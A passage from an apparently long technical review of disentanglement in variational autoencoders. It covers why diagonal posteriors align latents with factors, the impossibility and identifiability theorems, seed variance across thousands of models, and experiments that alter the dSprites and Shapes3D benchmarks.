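A diagonal posterior can't tilt relative to the latent axes, so training directly enforces the identity only for the diagonal entries. The remaining mismatch adds KL divergence, which in this example is the same 0.51 nats as before when the noise is small. Training can remove this extra divergence by changing the decoder until the off-diagonal entries on the right side of the identity average to zero.

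Allen then asks what the decoder would need for full disentanglement. In his definition, the probability density over generated images must split into independent one-dimensional densities, each controlled by a single latent. He proves that this happens exactly when the decoder meets two conditions almost everywhere:

- **C1:** the singular directions of the Jacobian in code space are the latent axes, so the latents change the image in perpendicular directions.
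- **C2:** how strongly one latent changes the image doesn't depend on the values of the other latents.

C1 is the geometric condition from before, and C2 is new. Under further assumptions, Allen also proves that the factors are identifiable.

The identity encourages C1 and C2 but does not guarantee them. Allen's derivation requires JᵀJ and the second-derivative term to each be diagonal at every point, whereas the identity concerns only their difference, averaged over the posterior. Off-diagonal entries could therefore cancel between the two terms or between points. Allen suggests that the lack of a guarantee may be why disentanglement in VAEs is so inconsistent.

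C2 also seems too strict for dSprites. A large square changes more pixels than a small one when both move one step to the right, so the effect of position depends on scale. A decoder that used the true factors as its latents would therefore violate C2, even though most people would call those latents perfectly disentangled. dSprites can only approximate the ideal case that the theorem describes.

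The identity also shows how beta can affect disentangling. A larger beta acts like more pixel noise, which shrinks the last term and widens the posterior. Each image then constrains the decoder over a larger region around its code, and the regions of different images overlap more. With a small beta, these regions are tiny, and the latents may follow different directions in different parts of the latent space.

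This suggests lowering beta during training, so that the axes form while the noise is wide and the details come later. When Allen tried this on dSprites, a constant beta of 1 gave good disentanglement but blurry images, and a constant 0.001 gave sharp images but poor disentanglement. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement. Burgess and colleagues used a similar schedule, a rising capacity target, though they justified it by the order in which factors enter the code.

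### Removing the diagonal posterior

The geometric explanation is easy to test. If the diagonal posterior determines the axes, replacing it with a more flexible one should reduce disentanglement, even though the model can then fit the data at least as well.

Rolínek and colleagues did this by giving the beta-VAE a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, with a beta of 4 and five latents, they compared it with several other models. The last column measures how far the Jacobian's singular directions are from the latent axes, and would be zero under perfect alignment:

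| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | not applicable | 1.86 |

Allowing the noise cloud to tilt removed most of the beta-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder. It also made the Jacobian almost as misaligned as a random decoder's, as the theory predicts. Across restarts of the same beta-VAE, better-aligned models tended to score higher.

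Allen compared diagonal and full posterior covariance matrices at several values of beta on dSprites, averaging over five runs. Both MIG and the alignment of the decoder's derivatives broadly increased with beta when the covariance was diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when it was full. This difference is hard to explain if beta works mainly by penalising dependence between latents, because beta weights total correlation in both models. The second-derivative term was less clearly diagonal than JᵀJ, so the evidence for C2 is weaker than for C1.

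On CelebA photographs, Allen found that diagonal and full-covariance posteriors gave reconstructions of similar quality, but the traversals separated features such as lighting and face direction more clearly with the diagonal posterior. The similar reconstruction quality makes it less likely that the full-covariance models score badly because they trained badly.

Simon and colleagues went further and replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, which allows clouds of many shapes. They kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same and trained ten seeds of each model:

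| Dataset and score | Beta-VAE | Beta-VAE with flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| dSprites, BetaVAE score | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
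| Shapes3D, BetaVAE score | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |

Every score fell, although the drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites is small compared with the variation between seeds. DCI disentanglement and MIG fell by about half or more, while the BetaVAE score fell much less. A rotated code would produce this pattern, because the BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier, which can still work well when the latents mix factors. The flow models may therefore have kept much of the information about the factors but spread it over several latents.

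Both models had the same prior and the same form of objective, so both had the same penalty on total correlation. A flexible posterior should also make the prior easier to match. If independence were the whole explanation, the flow model should have done at least as well. The experiment is strong evidence that the shape of the posterior matters.

The comparison with a flow posterior is weaker evidence about exactly why the latents line up with the factors. A flow posterior can change how much information the code holds, how many latents collapse and how well the model reconstructs at a given beta, and each of these affects disentanglement scores. It is also less obvious which single code should represent each image, since the mean of a curved or split posterior may lie where few codes fall. A stricter test would match the models on reconstruction error and KL divergence and measure the Jacobian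 in both. Rolínek and colleagues change less in their full-covariance comparison, because the posterior remains Gaussian, and they do measure the Jacobian.

Simon and colleagues explain their result partly with a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that VAE training leads to perpendicular columns. Allen argues that this proof is invalid. One step assumes that the difference between the squared lengths of two vectors is never larger than the squared length of the vectors' difference, but for the numbers 3 and 2, the difference between the squares is 5 and the square of the difference is 1. The objection does not affect the experimental results or the separate argument by Rolínek and colleagues.

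Penalising dependence still seems to help when the posterior is diagonal. In the same experiment by Simon and colleagues, the beta-TCVAE had an average DCI disentanglement score of 0.30 on dSprites and FactorVAE had 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the beta-VAE. On Shapes3D they averaged 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.53. These gains are smaller than the loss from the flow posterior on Shapes3D. Scores on Shapes3D also vary so much between seeds that ten runs are too few to establish the gain there with much confidence.

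## Can the factors be found without labels, and how reliably?

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method using only images can recover the true factors in every case, however many images it has. Their theorem does not rule out methods that succeed under extra assumptions, and several later theorems give assumptions that are sufficient. Measuring how often trained models find the factors in practice requires experiments with many seeds.

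### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that d independent factors generate the images, where d is at least 2, and that their joint density is p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). According to the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, so ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

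The coordinates of f(z) are therefore a second set of independent factors, each of which mixes all the original ones. If a decoder g produces the images from z, then the decoder g(f⁻¹(·)) produces the same images from f(z), with the same probabilities.

The easiest case to prove has two independent standard Gaussian factors. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2)

Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

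w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Squaring and adding these cancels the cross terms, so w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂². A rotation also preserves areas. The density of (w₁, w₂) therefore has the same formula as the density of (z₁, z₂), so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

Two simulators can produce the same images with the same frequencies from different factors. In the first, z₁ sets an object's size and z₂ its brightness. In the second, the factors are w₁ and w₂, and the program calculates size as (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and brightness as (w₁ + w₂)/√2. A method that learns one latent for size and one for brightness has disentangled the first simulator's factors but not the second's, because changing w₁ alone changes both latents. More images can't help, because the image distributions are identical. Most people would say that size and brightness are the natural factors, but that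 preference doesn't come from the image distribution.

This argument relies on the roundness of the Gaussian, but the theorem also covers factors without that symmetry. For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the proof goes through Gaussians in three steps:

1. Convert each factor to a standard Gaussian with Φ⁻¹, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x.
2. Rotate the two Gaussians by 45 degrees.
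3. Convert each result back to a uniform variable with Φ.

For example, the factor values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). If only the first factor changes, dropping to 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0.5), so both new coordinates change. For other continuous distributions, the first and last steps use each factor's own cumulative distribution. Any rotation works if every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, so there are infinitely many such functions.

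The theorem assumes continuous factors, but the same problem arises with the finite grids of values in dSprites and Shapes3D. In a dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles, with all four combinations equally common, one can describe each object by its shape and colour, or by its shape and whether it belongs to the group "blue squares and yellow circles". Like colour, membership of that group is independent of shape, splits the objects evenly and, together with shape, identifies each object, so the frequencies give no reason to prefer colour.

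Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA can't identify its sources in general. Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is constructing alternative factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative processes, but real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs inductive biases in both the model and the dataset. The model must favour a particular set of solutions, and those solutions must match the dataset's true factors. The theorem is therefore consistent with the fact that beta-VAEs often learn separate latents for position and scale on dSprites.

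The theorem also assumes that nothing is known about the decoder. The decoder for the mixed factors has to undo f before generating an image, and it may change the pixels quite differently from the original decoder. Some researchers have used this difference to prove that factors are identifiable under certain restrictions on the decoder. Others leave the decoder almost unrestricted and give the method more than isolated images.

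### Extra information: groups and time

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2020) assumes that each image comes with an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time index. The factors must be independent once that variable is known, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. The paper builds on an earlier result by Hyvärinen and colleagues. According to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022), that result can identify arbitrary nonlinear mixing under suitable assumptions.

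The two Gaussian factors show why such a variable helps. Suppose both have variance 1 in one group of images, but the first has variance 4 in another. In the first group, the factors rotated by 45 degrees are still independent. In the second, each rotated factor has variance 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, giving a correlation of −0.6. Requiring independence in every group therefore rules out the rotated factors but not the original ones. The extra variable would not help if the variances were the same in every group.

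Time can play a similar role. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2021), Klindt and colleagues use pairs of neighbouring video frames. They assume that the factors change independently and sparsely, with many tiny changes and a few large ones. Suppose that, of two factors, only the first changes, by 1. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, the same change moves one latent by 0.71 and the other by −0.71. The sum of the squared changes is 1 in both codes, so a Gaussian model of change gives them the same likelihood. But the sum of the absolute changes rises from 1 to 1.41, so a sparse model gives the original factors a higher likelihood.

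These are good answers to the theorem, but they change the task by requiring more than isolated images. dSprites and Shapes3D have no group labels or time order, so researchers must use the recorded factors to build groups or sequences. Simon and colleagues also object that auxiliary variables are not always available and add an undesirable degree of supervision.

### Restricting how latents change the image

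Buchholz and colleagues also study isolated images, and ask how much freedom the decoder can have before the factors stop being identifiable. With a linear decoder, the factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. The paper proves that they are also identifiable with a conformal decoder, under mild conditions on the factor distributions. Near every point, a conformal map acts like a rotation combined with a uniform rescaling, so it preserves angles. This is restrictive because all factors must change the image equally strongly at any given point, though the result also extends to decoders that first stretch each factor separately.

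A larger class requires only that different latents change the image in perpendicular directions, which a VAE's diagonal posterior encourages. For this class, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property called local identifiability. Roughly, this means that one can't reach a false solution by gradually deforming the true one, but separate false solutions may still exist. Allen cites their work as proof that perpendicular effects alone do not make factors identifiable.

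The earlier example of a ball on a field runs into a problem if the ball's position follows a round Gaussian distribution instead of a uniform one. The ball's distance from the centre and its angle around the centre are then independent, and so are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Both pairs of coordinates satisfy independence and perpendicularity, even though each pair is an entangled version of the other.

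Simon and colleagues nevertheless prove two identifiability results for decoders with perpendicular effects, using further assumptions that resolve the apparent conflict. The decoder must be invertible and real-analytic (so smooth that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere). Moving one factor to the end of its range must also not erase the effects of the others. Distance and angle fail this requirement because the angle makes no difference at distance zero.

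When two decoders fit the same data, a rotation at each point maps the directions in which one decoder's latents change the image onto the other's. A further assumption is that if this rotation stays constant when any single latent varies, it also stays constant when several vary together.

The proof rescales every latent to run from 0 to 1, so that the codes fill a cube. The map from one decoder's codes to the other's must then send faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along an edge, the rotation between the two sets of directions can therefore only reorder the latents or flip their signs. It can't switch between these options without a jump, so it is constant along every edge that meets a given corner. The assumption about joint variation extends this to all directions at the corner, and smoothness extends it to the whole cube. The two codes must therefore agree, apart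 from the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each.

Proposition 1 applies when the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Proposition 2 allows dependent factors, provided that their ranges are bounded and every combination of their values can occur. Correlated factors such as altitude and temperature would qualify, because high altitude and high temperature can occur together, as in a heated room on a mountain.

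The results are only as convincing as these assumptions. The assumption about joint variation is hard to check for any particular dataset because it compares two decoders. Simon and colleagues describe perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a concept rather than as a property to verify. The Gaussian condition in Proposition 1 is also awkward because the proposition allows each factor to be rescaled separately, and a suitable rescaling can make any continuous factor Gaussian. Buchholz and colleagues avoid this problem in their result on stretched factors by placing the condition on the observed data.

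Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on artificial data, with 30 runs for each configuration. Flows with a penalty for effects that are not perpendicular often came close to recovering the factors, even when the factors were dependent. For six independent factors, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.96 ± 0.05 with the penalty and 0.71 ± 0.05 without it. Some runs failed because the learned code folded onto itself, and results were worse with nine factors. An additional penalty at the boundary made training more reliable but required some prior knowledge of the factors' range.

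Allen's Theorem 6.5 uses a different restriction. It assumes that the factors are Gaussian, that the learned decoder reproduces the true density of images exactly, and that both the decoder and the true image generator meet his conditions C1 (perpendicular effects) and C2 (the strength of each latent's effect doesn't depend on the other latents). C2 excludes the distance-and-angle code because a given change of angle moves a distant point further than a near one.

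The theorem also requires the log-density of the images to curve by a different amount in each direction, almost everywhere. A round Gaussian doesn't meet this condition because its log-density curves equally in all directions. When all the conditions hold, the decoder recovers the factors up to order and sign. Allen points out that the impossibility proofs that he knows of depend on rotating a Gaussian prior, which C1 prohibits.

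| Approach | Main assumptions | Do dSprites and Shapes3D meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | Factors independent given the variable; distributions that vary enough with it | No such variable |
| Time | Independent, sparse changes between frames | No time order |
| Simon, Proposition 1 | Perpendicular effects; smoothness, boundary and joint-variation conditions; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | Independence yes, the rest only partly |
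| Simon, Proposition 2 | Same conditions on the decoder; bounded factors, all combinations possible | All combinations yes, the rest only partly |
| Allen, Theorem 6.5 | C1 and C2 for both generator and decoder; matching densities; no ties | Only approximately |

"Partly" is an overstatement for dSprites, where shape is discrete and the images don't always determine the rotation. The theorems explain why success is possible on data of this kind, but they don't guarantee it for either dataset. They also assume a model that fits the data perfectly, but training can stop at a poor solution.

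### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on the method, its settings and chance. They compared six methods: the beta-VAE, FactorVAE, the beta-TCVAE, the two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, their name for the model with a rising capacity target. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, such as values of beta from 1 to 16, with 50 seeds per setting on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The datasets were dSprites, its three harder versions, Shapes3D, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys).

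All the models had the same convolutional architecture, ten latents and 300,000 training steps. The researchers fixed the regularisation strengths in advance and didn't add any after seeing the results. Adding more would have favoured whichever method they tuned most.

No method was consistently best, and the ranges of scores overlapped heavily. In many cases, a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed outscored one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Predicting each model's score from its training objective alone explained, on average, 37% of the variance in scores. Adding the regularization strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed.

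These averages hide large differences. The objective explained about 63% of the variance on Scream-dSprites and 65% on SmallNORB, averaged over the six scores, but only 19% to 34% on the other five datasets. The seed's share also depends on the score, as the percentages of variance explained on the two main datasets show:

| Score | dSprites, objective | dSprites, objective and strength | Shapes3D, objective | Shapes3D, objective and strength |
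|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 29% | 59% | 31% | 61% |
| FactorVAE | 47% | 54% | 14% | 53% |
| MIG | 26% | 72% | 20% | 59% |
| DCI disentanglement | 41% | 77% | 21% | 78% |
| SAP | 31% | 56% | 10% | 35% |
| Modularity | 29% | 39% | 26% | 49% |

The choice of method and strength accounts for more than three quarters of the variance in DCI disentanglement on both datasets, while the random seed accounts for nearly half of the variance in the FactorVAE score. These percentages depend on which strengths the experiment included. A wider range would probably have made strength look more important and the seed less so.

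Locatello and colleagues list clear limits to their study. They used only convolutional networks and never varied the number of latents, the optimiser or the batch size. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent and uniformly distributed factors. A method might have done better with strengths outside the six values tested for it. The study is strong evidence that these six methods were unreliable in their standard form, but weaker evidence about other architectures.

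### Does a higher score help later learning?

Researchers often justify disentanglement by saying that it should let a later model learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on a simple task, predicting the factor values from the code. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees on 10 to 10,000 labelled examples.

On dSprites and its variants, models with higher disentanglement scores generally gave more accurate predictions of the factors, except when the score was modularity. The link was weaker on Shapes3D and weak or absent on some other datasets. Even where the link exists, it may not be due to disentanglement. Several scores also rise when the code contains more information about the factors, which itself makes them easier to predict.

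The researchers measured efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with higher efficiency, although MIG and DCI disentanglement were linked to it on Shapes3D when the predictor was boosted trees. The ratio can rate a useless code above a good one. A code that gives 20% accuracy with either number of examples gets a perfect 1, while a code that improves from 60% to 90% gets 0.67. Some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites looked efficient for this reason.

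Locatello and colleagues advise caution about the negative result because few of their models were reliably disentangled. They also note that the experiment didn't test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness. The experiment does show that we can't assume disentanglement improves data efficiency.

### Choosing a model without labels

Even if half of the training runs work, a user who trains many models will have difficulty identifying a good one without labels.

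Locatello and colleagues found no regularisation strength that worked well for a method across all datasets. They also tested quantities that can be calculated without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the full VAE objective and total correlation. Some of these correlated with disentanglement in some cases, but not consistently.

Another option is to tune a method on a labelled dataset such as dSprites and reuse the settings elsewhere. In 10,000 comparisons with a randomly chosen model, the transferred settings did at least as well 59.3% of the time when both datasets used the same disentanglement score, and 54.9% of the time when the score also changed. Ties count as successes, so the real advantage may be slightly smaller. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which are nearly the same dataset, but not between the others. Good settings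 also don't show which seeds have failed.

Duan and colleagues (2020) proposed a more promising rule in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They train several models with the same settings but different seeds, and compare the models' latents on the same images. If two models have found the true factors, each latent in one should match a single latent in the other, apart from its sign. Entangled models can mix the factors in many ways, so they should agree less. For example, if two latents in one model are rotated by 45 degrees relative to those in the other, each correlates at about 0.71 with two latents instead of at 1 with a single one. The method ignores latents that carry almost no information and prefers models that agree with the others. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its rankings broadly agreed with scores that use the labels.

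Agreement between models is useful evidence that their latents are correct, but not proof. PCA finds nearly the same directions every time because the data's variance fixes them, even when those directions mix several factors. A group of VAEs could likewise share a bias towards the wrong axes, or all fail to encode the same factor. Correct models can also differ from each other. For example, two models may cut the circle of hues at different points, which lowers the correlation between their hue latents. The method also multiplies the compute needed for training, and it can't find a good model if none of the settings produces one.

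Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, also distinguish latents that match the true factors from latents that merely reappear in every run. They aim for the second kind because the true factors of natural images are unknown. Their results suggest that latents can be more reproducible without matching the true factors better. On photographs of faces, one setting of their method reproduced about 121 latents between runs and another only 25, but the setting with 25 scored higher on a measure that compares latents with labelled facial attributes (1.00 vs. 0.72).

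### Results from 2026

Galperin and Köthe's method, the entropy-ordered flow, applies the idea of perpendicular effects directly. It trains a normalising flow with the penalty

penalty = Σ log |cᵢ| − log V

where |cᵢ| is the length of the Jacobian's column i and V is the volume of the box that the columns span. Like the noise cost in a VAE, the penalty is smallest when the columns are perpendicular, where it is zero. In the earlier example with singular values of 3 and 1, the code rotated by 45 degrees has a penalty of ln(5/3), or 0.51.

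Calculating every column for every image would be too slow, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge for their own version. Galperin and Köthe calculate one randomly chosen column per image, which gives the right penalty on average. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow. Afterwards, they rank the latents by how much the images vary along each one. On dSprites and Shapes3D, this variation drops sharply after roughly as many latents as there are true factors, so the size of the code doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

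They compared two strengths of the penalty, λ, with four VAE methods. The table shows averages and standard deviations over seeds:

| Model | dSprites, MIG | dSprites, DCI | Shapes3D, MIG | Shapes3D, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± < 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |
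| Beta-TCVAE | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.06 |
| FactorVAE | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± < 0.01 |

The new method is competitive but doesn't clearly beat the 2018 beta-TCVAE. The better value of λ depends on the dataset and, on Shapes3D, on the score. AnnealedVAE has the highest MIG on Shapes3D but one of the lowest DCI scores. The main lessons of the 2019 study therefore still apply. On dSprites, no model gets more than about a quarter of the maximum on either score, partly because of the awkward rotation factor.

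The spread between seeds also understates the uncertainty in a method's score. In the ten-seed experiment by Simon and colleagues, FactorVAE had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.68 ± 0.08 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.14 ± 0.05 in the table. That gap is too large to come from seeds alone. The two groups probably used different training lengths, settings or versions of the score, and any of these can evidently matter more than the choice between published methods. A new method's advantage over baselines from another paper is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless someone has trained both under the same conditions.

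In the same ten-seed experiment, beta-TCVAE averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some runs must have been far better disentangled than others. FactorVAE had a similar average but was much more consistent, which makes it the safer choice for someone who can't use labels to discard failed runs.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are another way to look for the factors. In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced EncDiff, which passes each part of the code to a diffusion model as a separate input. It achieved a nearly perfect FactorVAE score on Shapes3D. But DIP-VAE-II also came close to the maximum in the 2025 comparison of five scores, so the FactorVAE score leaves little room to show an improvement on this dataset. Simon and colleagues expect perpendicular effects to help diffusion models too, since these models don't share the VAE's penalty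 on information in the code.

### Revisiting the 99% score

The beta-VAE's original BetaVAE score of 99.23% on dSprites is much higher than most later results:

| Experiment | BetaVAE score on dSprites | Runs included |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues, 2017 | 99.23% | Upper half of the scores |
| Fil and colleagues, 2021 | 89% ± 16 | All |
| L-VAE paper, 2025 (beta of 2) | 97% | Spread not reported |
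| Simon and colleagues, 2026 | 82% ± 8 | All ten seeds |

Selecting only the upper half of runs could explain most of the gap between the first two rows, because the results vary so much that this half could easily average 99%.

Selection alone can't explain the 2026 result. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 82% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the upper half averages only about 88%. The experiments also differ in setup. Higgins and colleagues used fully connected networks and scored four factors, leaving out shape. Simon and colleagues followed the 2019 study's setup, with convolutional networks and shape as a fifth factor.

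The fifth factor could account for much of the difference. Suppose a model encodes both positions and scale perfectly but ignores shape and rotation. With four factors, it gets 100% because of the flaw that Kim and Mnih found. With five, elimination only narrows the fixed factor down to shape or rotation, so the classifier has to guess. It is right every time for the three encoded factors and half the time for the other two, which gives 80%. The same model could therefore score close to the 2017 figure with four factors and close to the 2026 figure with five.

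## How much depends on the way the datasets were built?

dSprites and Shapes3D suit a VAE in two ways. Many of their factors change the pixels in roughly perpendicular directions, which a diagonal posterior favours, and all of their factors are statistically independent. Researchers have tested how much each convenience matters by changing the datasets and training the same models again.

### Redirecting the local variance

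Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, propose that all VAE-based methods succeed on these datasets for the same reason. A VAE does something like PCA around each image, so its latents follow the directions in which nearby images vary most. On dSprites and Shapes3D, those directions happen to match the factors. If this is right, changing the directions of greatest local variance without changing the factors should make the models fail to disentangle them.

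A small change to a dataset's images can change which latents are best for a VAE. Suppose one unit of factor a moves the image by 1 in pixel space, and one unit of factor b moves it by 1.1 in a perpendicular direction. Suppose also that a faint pattern is added in pixels that neither factor affects, and its brightness rises by 0.5 for each unit of (a + b)/√2. The directions in factor space along which the image changes most and least turn by 25 degrees, so the best latents for the VAE mix the two factors. If the factors had moved the image by 3 and 1 instead, the same pattern would turn these directions by less than 1 degree.

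Zietlow and colleagues train a network to find a suitable pattern for each dataset. They rely on the fact that beta-VAEs with different seeds score very differently, which suggests that an entangled code fits the original images nearly as well as a disentangled one. The procedure is:

1. Train beta-VAEs with many seeds on the original images, and pick the runs with the highest and lowest MIG.
2. Freeze both encoders and keep giving them the original images, so that their codes don't change.
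3. Train a new network that takes an image's factor values and produces a pattern to add to the image. Its loss is the reconstruction error from the entangled code minus the error from the disentangled code. Both decoders keep training to reconstruct the altered images.
4. Add the patterns to the whole dataset and train new models on it from scratch.

The pattern network first reduces the factor values to a single number, so each pattern depends on one mixture of the factors. For Shapes3D, the researchers got better results with four entangled and four disentangled models than with one of each. The entangled models all mixed wall hue and viewing angle in much the same way. In the plane of two latents, hue corresponded to the angle around the centre and viewing angle to the distance from it.

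The alteration preserves every label and introduces no new source of variation. It changes each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are faint, but a change of 0.1 in all 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image adds up to a squared difference of 41. Rotating a 200-pixel square in place produces a squared difference of at most about 69, so the alteration can change an image by an amount comparable to the weakest factor.

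### Scores before and after

Zietlow and colleagues retrained four VAE methods, including SlowVAE, the model by Klindt and colleagues that learns from neighbouring video frames. They also retrained permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which isn't a VAE. PCL trains an encoder to help a classifier distinguish real consecutive images from shuffled pairs, and has no decoder. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum size as the patterns. The table shows the average MIG over ten seeds:

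| Model | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

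On Shapes3D, the beta-VAE's score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did not lower any VAE's score.

The dSprites results are less clear. Noise alone accounts for more than half of the beta-VAE's drop, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the alteration did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little from one another that noise hides the weaker factors, such as rotation. The standard deviations, mostly around 0.1, are also large compared with some of the drops.

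Other scores fell less than MIG. On Shapes3D, the beta-VAE's DCI disentanglement dropped from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56. SlowVAE's FactorVAE score on dSprites stayed at 0.77. MIG may have fallen furthest partly because the researchers had used it to choose the entangled and disentangled models.

PCL's scores hardly changed, so the altered images still contain what a method needs to find the factors. PCL and SlowVAE both get extra information from the order of the images, but SlowVAE's MIG on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. The obvious remaining difference is that SlowVAE reconstructs pixels from a noisy code. This supports the hypothesis, though PCL is only one method, and someone might be able to design a different alteration that lowers its scores.

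Zietlow and colleagues also checked whether retuning the VAEs would restore disentanglement on Shapes3D. Much stronger regularisation partly restored it, but only once the models used fewer latents than there were factors. They discarded those runs, which is reasonable because such models can't give every factor its own latent.

### When pixel distances carry no information

Michlo and colleagues make a related argument about distances. They build on Burgess and colleagues' point that a VAE gives similar images similar codes. In dSprites and Shapes3D, images with similar factor values usually have similar pixels, so the model can arrange sizes or positions in the right order from pixel similarity alone.

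To break this link, Michlo and colleagues built a dataset called XYSquares. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, on an 8 × 8 grid of positions. The six factors are the squares' horizontal and vertical positions, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 images. Moving one square to another cell turns off 64 of the image's 12,288 colour values and turns on 64 others, so the mean squared difference between the two images is 0.0104 whether the square moves one cell or seven.

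The beta-VAE scored very poorly on XYSquares. So did Ada-GVAE, a version that gets some supervision by training on pairs of images that share some factor values. The scores improved when the researchers moved the grid positions closer together so that a square's neighbouring positions overlapped.

They then went back to the original grid and changed the loss instead. The new loss also compared blurred copies of the image and its reconstruction, using a blur 63 pixels wide, so the error depended on how far a square was from its correct position. Disentanglement improved greatly. The images and factors were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that the reconstruction loss matters, although choosing the blur required knowing that position was important.

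Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is "largely accidental" and that researchers have focused too much on the KL penalty. The second claim seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the penalty makes the codes overlap, and rotating a code preserves all the distances within it. Pixel distances can explain why a latent orders sizes correctly, but not why size has its own latent.

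The size of a factor's effect on the pixels also matters. On Shapes3D, two images that differ only in wall hue have an average squared difference of 0.112, compared with 0.012 for viewing angle. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (*Is Disentanglement all you need?*, 2021) call factors with large effects "loud". They compared two sets of dSprites data, one in which position was much louder than the other factors and one in which it was about as loud. A weakly supervised VAE learned the other three factors considerably less well when position was much louder. Models trained directly on factor labels were much less affected.

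### Making the factors correlated

The benchmarks are also convenient because their factors vary independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give foot length and body height as an example of correlated factors. People can imagine either one changing alone, but tall people usually have longer feet, so a model might encode both as a single "size".

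They created five correlated datasets by sampling some combinations of factor values more often than others:

- Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle
- Shapes3D: object colour and object size
- Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle
- dSprites: rotation and horizontal position
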